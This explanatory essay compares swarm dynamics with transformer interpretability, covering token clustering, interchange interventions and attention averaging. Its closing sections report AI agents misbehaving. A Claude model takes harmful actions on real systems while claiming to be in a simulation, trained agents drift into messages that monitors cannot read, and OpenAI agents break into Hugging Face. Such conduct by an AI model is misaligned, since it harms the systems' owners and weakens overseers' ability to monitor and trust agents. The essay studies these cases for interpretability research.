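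Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens as particles and the layers as moments in time. In their simplest model, every vector $x_i$ has length one and changes according to

$$\dot x_i=\mathbf P^{\perp}_{x_i}\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}x_j\right),\qquad Z_i=\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_k\rangle}.$$

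The product $\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ measures how similar two tokens are. It is 1 if their arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The exponential turns similarity into a weight, and dividing by $Z_i$ makes the weights add up to one. A larger $\beta$ concentrates more of the weight on similar tokens. $\mathbf P^{\perp}_{x_i}$ keeps only the part of the pull that turns the arrow, so the arrow's length doesn't change.

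Vicsek's agents also turn towards an average direction, but they count every neighbour within a fixed radius equally and ignore all others. The three headings from the earlier example, 0, 30 and 90 degrees, can serve as tokens for comparison. With $\beta$ at 1, the token at 0 gives 45 per cent of its weight to itself, 39 per cent to the token at 30 and 16 per cent to the token at 90. With $\beta$ at 10, these shares become 79 per cent, 21 per cent and almost nothing. The tokens at 0 and 30 then turn towards each other, while the token at 90 turns towards them at about an eighteenth of the speed of the token at 0.

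The same thing happens with many tokens. In Geshkovski and colleagues' simulations, the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge in pairs, much more slowly, until only one is left. They also cite an earlier proof by other mathematicians that, for any $\beta$, the tokens gather at a single point in the long run if the vectors have at least three dimensions. A real transformer may not reach that point, because it has a limited number of layers and the stage with several clusters can last a very long time. If it did, it would be useless, because there would be no differences between tokens left for it to use. In an earlier paper, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), the same four researchers showed that where the clusters form depends on the initial tokens, so the clusters still carry information about the text.

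### How far the particles are from a trained model

Geshkovski and colleagues compared this prediction with a trained language model, ALBERT XLarge v2. They gave it one paragraph from Wikipedia and measured how similar the tokens were to each other at different layers. Clusters formed gradually over the model's 24 layers and became stronger when the researchers extended it to 48. This is encouraging, but ALBERT is a favourable case because, like the simple model, it uses the same weights at every layer. Most language models learn different weights for each layer.

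The simple model also leaves out much of a transformer. A real layer has several attention heads, each of which uses its own trained weights to calculate a weighted average, and a feed-forward step that processes each token separately. Geshkovski and colleagues consider the feed-forward step critical in practice and say the mathematics of the full system remains open.

Other researchers have added some of the missing features:

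- In models that write text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that tokens still end up at one point in the simplest case, again after a very long period with several clusters.
- Networks begin training with random weights. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, show that this randomness can drive two tokens to opposite points instead of the same one.
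- *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds that broad averaging, with a small $\beta$, erases the initial differences between tokens, but that a minimal model also has many stable arrangements with separate clusters.
- *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) considers how training can lead tokens back out of a cluster.

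Collapse to one point therefore describes how attention tends to behave on its own better than it describes a working model. It helps explain why tokens become too alike in a network's later layers, a problem engineers had already noticed. It doesn't explain why a model gives a particular answer, just as the Toner–Tu equations describe little of what an individual bird does.

### When a simplified account is sound

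Swarm researchers replace many agents with a few group-level numbers, and interpretability researchers replace many neurons with the few variables of an algorithm. Both can check the simplification by testing whether simplifying first and then running the simplified model gives the same answer as running the full system and then simplifying.

Suppose five agents each go left or right, and the simplified account keeps only the number going right. If every agent joins the majority of the whole group, that number is enough to predict the next step, since three going right always become five. Now suppose the agents form a ring, and at each step they all update at once, each joining the majority among itself and its two immediate neighbours. If they start as right, right, right, left, left, nobody changes direction and three still go right. If they start as right, right, left, right, left, four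 go right after one step. Both groups start with three going right, so no rule based on that number alone can predict both results.

Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction extends this check to interventions. The simple account must still predict the result correctly after someone changes something inside the system. This matters because two algorithms can produce the same output for every input and still work differently.

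For example, a network that correctly adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, or it might add the last two and then the first. Its ordinary outputs can't show which. A researcher who suspects that certain neurons hold the intermediate sum can test the two algorithms as follows:

1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 9, and record the activity of those neurons.
2. Run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activity of those neurons with the recorded activity.
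3. Compare the output with what each algorithm predicts. If the neurons hold the sum of the first two numbers, the recorded value is 9 and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If they hold the sum of the last two, it is 14 and the output should be 1 + 14 = 15. If they play no part, the output should still be 6.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines a network's interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of these tests in which its output matches the algorithm's prediction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this score as a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is, which allows for explanations that are only partly right.

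The test follows the same logic as the experiment with a locust between two virtual bands, in which rival rules predicted different movements. But nobody can record a locust's neural activity in one situation and insert it in another. Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and change every part of an artificial neural network with perfect precision, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies.

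The standard also works for simulated populations. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), which claims to be the first use of causal abstraction on agent-based models, trains a simpler model to match both a simulation's ordinary behaviour and its response to interventions. It reports that this works better than training on ordinary behaviour alone. Researchers could apply the same test to Itkin's stand-ins for societies of language-model agents. For example, a stand-in that reproduces a simulated economy should still match it after the tax rate changes in both.

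### Several explanations for one network

Even with this much control, researchers may not arrive at a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The same rule determined whether the two coin-tossing agents succeeded, since they had to choose differently from each other. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every possible circuit, which is a set of neurons and connections that forms a path from input to output.

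They tried both of the usual ways to explain a network. One is to find a circuit that produces the behaviour, then work out what it computes. The other is to propose an algorithm, then look for neurons that carry it out.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which circuit produces the behaviour? | Many circuits compute XOR perfectly on their own |
| What does a given circuit compute? | Several interpretations fit its activity |
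| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the algorithms tested match it perfectly |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | Several sets of neurons fit each algorithm |

One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each true or false, and its activity equals the number that are true. A researcher who counts any activity above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron detects whether at least one input is true. With a cut-off of 1.5, the researcher will conclude that it detects whether both are true. Each interpretation fits all four possible combinations of inputs.

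This problem is worse than the one with locusts, where a new experiment could help choose between the rival rules. Both XOR algorithms had already passed the interchange interventions perfectly, so more interventions of that kind wouldn't separate them.

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. One is to drop the demand for a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict or change what the network does. Another, for those who think understanding requires a single explanation, is to set stricter criteria. A third is to check each explanation against several kinds of evidence. They also note that philosophers of science often accept more than one explanation of the same thing, usually because the explanations serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. That doesn't account for their own result, since they kept the purpose and the type of simplification fixed.

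XOR has only four possible inputs, so few tests could rule out a wrong explanation. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, but it also has far more circuits than anyone can check, so the experiment can't show how common the problem is in large models. Some of the ambiguity may also come from the network itself. If two circuits can each compute the answer, the network may be using both, and it would be a mistake to name only one. If an engineer disabled that one to remove a dangerous behaviour, the behaviour might continue.

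### Where the likeness fails

In most of the swarm models described so far, two agents can swap places without affecting the group. Dyson and colleagues could describe marching locusts by the balance between the two directions because it didn't matter which locusts were going which way.

Tokens in Geshkovski and colleagues' model are interchangeable in the same sense. They all follow the same rule, and reordering them only reorders the results. In a full transformer, the order of the tokens matters, but each layer still applies the same weights to all of them.

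Neurons and attention heads differ from one another because training gives each one its own weights. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to an output when it is active and another subtracts 1. When only the first is active, the output is +1, and when only the second is active, it is −1. Their average activity is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish opposite outputs.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures what averaging keeps and loses in trained language models. The researchers kept every attention head and word separate and averaged only over the texts in which the words appeared. For each head, they recorded the average weight that one word, such as "cold", gives to another, such as "October". From these averages and the model's own weights, they predicted how the average vector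 of each of the 1,000 most common tokens would change from layer to layer.

The table shows how closely the predicted vectors matched the real ones, averaged over all layers. A score of 1 would mean they pointed in exactly the same direction.

| What the prediction uses | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token's own average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Each token on its own, without any context | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
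| The same average attention for every token | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Average attention randomly swapped between tokens | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

Averaging works well here, though part of the match doesn't require context. It was less accurate for two Llama models, mainly because their feed-forward steps have more strongly curved responses, which also made averages misleading for cockroaches. The last two rows show that the prediction depends on keeping the tokens distinct. Giving every token the same attention pattern makes the prediction worse, and giving each token another token's pattern makes it worse still.

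These results concern a token's average vector over many texts. Adler and colleagues tested what a model loses on a particular text when its attention is replaced with an average that depends on which words are present but not on their order. They did this in Pythia models of three sizes, at 19 stages of training, for the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up about 65 per cent of the text.

During roughly the first 100 steps of training, replacing the models' attention with the average made almost no difference, even though the models were improving quickly. After about step 128, models with the replacement began to predict the next word less well than the originals, and the gap kept growing. It widened sharply around the time that Pythia models develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. At the end of training, the larger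 models were better than the smaller ones with their own attention but about equally good with the average, so most of what they had gained was in the part that averaging removes.

Adler and colleagues therefore use the average as a baseline, much as swarm researchers use agents that don't interact. When they ranked GPT-2's heads by how far their output departed from the average, heads already known for using the context of a particular text were near the top. Some heads that mainly track a word's position also ranked highly, so a large departure can help identify heads to study, but it doesn't explain what they do.

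### Inside the agents and between them

Explaining a group of language-model agents means explaining both how messages pass between agents and how each agent's neural network processes them. Most of the work described earlier, including that of Riedl and of De Marzo and colleagues, doesn't look inside the model, so it doesn't identify which parts of the network produce an agent's choices.

Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) argue in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* that existing studies document how groups go wrong without explaining why. They suggest writing a "mechanism card" for each failure. The card would list the responsible parts of the network and the causal evidence for them, how information passes between agents, testable predictions, and recommended places to intervene. In their hypothetical example, two agents talk each other into excluding a group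 of people from a forum because an attention head in one agent copies harmful words from the other, and weakening that copying prevents the decision. The paper reports no experiment.

An interchange intervention could trace conformity to activity inside a model. The agent in the earlier example, with a conformity of 2 and a bias of 0.2, chooses the first opinion only 23 per cent of the time when three-quarters of the others support the second. When three-quarters support the first, De Marzo and colleagues' curve gives 94 per cent. A researcher could record the activity of a few attention heads while the model reads the list that favours the first opinion, then insert it while the model reads the list that favours the second. If those heads carry all the information about the majority, the agent should choose the first opinion about 94 per cent of the time instead of 23. A smaller rise would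 suggest that other parts of the network carry some of that information.

The same test could help answer Itkin's question of why some models conform less when the list of agents grows. In Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the majority may leave a weaker trace in the network when the list is long, or the trace may be just as clear but have less effect on the answer. The two cases would look the same in a conformity curve, but adding the totals to the prompt should help with the first and might do little for the second.

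*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with what the agents write. Traditional swarm models are easy to interpret because each agent is simple. Language-model agents are complex, but they communicate in words, so people can read their exchanges and question the agents afterwards. The paper lists six sources of evidence about an agent: its behaviour, the inputs that affect its output, the concepts in its internal activity, its circuits, its own explanations, and the traces it leaves in shared files and tools. It recommends combining them because an agent's own account can be incomplete or deceptive.

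Some of the researchers who proposed agentic microphysics are less confident that readable messages are enough. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may rely on internal distinctions for which people have no concept. A group of such agents would then be hard to understand because there would be too many exchanges to follow and because some of the internal states behind them would have no name. The paper recommends tracking both the messages between agents and the internal states those messages produce.

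The proposal gives only hypothetical examples of such distinctions, none identified in a real model. It also includes a mathematical argument that a network's states can be grouped in more ways than anyone could describe. But most of those groupings would be arbitrary, and the researchers accept that only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses. Their advice to track both levels is sensible even if every important distinction turns out to have an ordinary name.

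### What agents' words are evidence of

A complete message log contains the exact text that each agent read, whatever the sender's network was doing when it produced it. Researchers studying fish have no such record and must infer from the fish's positions which neighbours a fish was responding to.

A message is weaker evidence of why an agent sent it. Suppose an agent writes that it chose an option because of its cost. If the researcher reverses the majority shown in the agent's prompt without changing the costs, and the agent then changes its choice nine times out of ten, the explanation left out something important. Najarro and colleagues cite evidence that a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer) and its answers to questions about its internal state are unreliable on their own. They also cite work finding that models can report such states correctly to a limited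 extent.

A case from 2026 shows that a model's stated beliefs can be misleading about why it acts as it does. Anthropic told some of its Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a setup mistake gave them access to real systems. According to Pierucci and colleagues' *Xeno-Interpretability*, one model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the harmful actions, so the stated belief may not explain them. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its chain of thought alone.

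Training can also change what messages mean. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which agents started with ordinary language but drifted away from it when training rewarded them only for succeeding at a task. Their messages remained useful to one another, but a monitor that only reads messages would become less reliable as the agents got better at working together.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to explain the agents' behaviour as a group from logs. *Xeno-Interpretability* reports that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and that the volume of material made the events hard to reconstruct.

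Logs like these can show that one agent read a message and then acted, but not that it would have acted differently without the message. A researcher could test this in a safe copy of a simpler task by running the agent many times from the same point, with the message left in, removed, or replaced by one with the opposite content. If the agent's choices changed, the researcher could then use an interchange intervention on the same model to look for the internal activity through which the message affected those choices.
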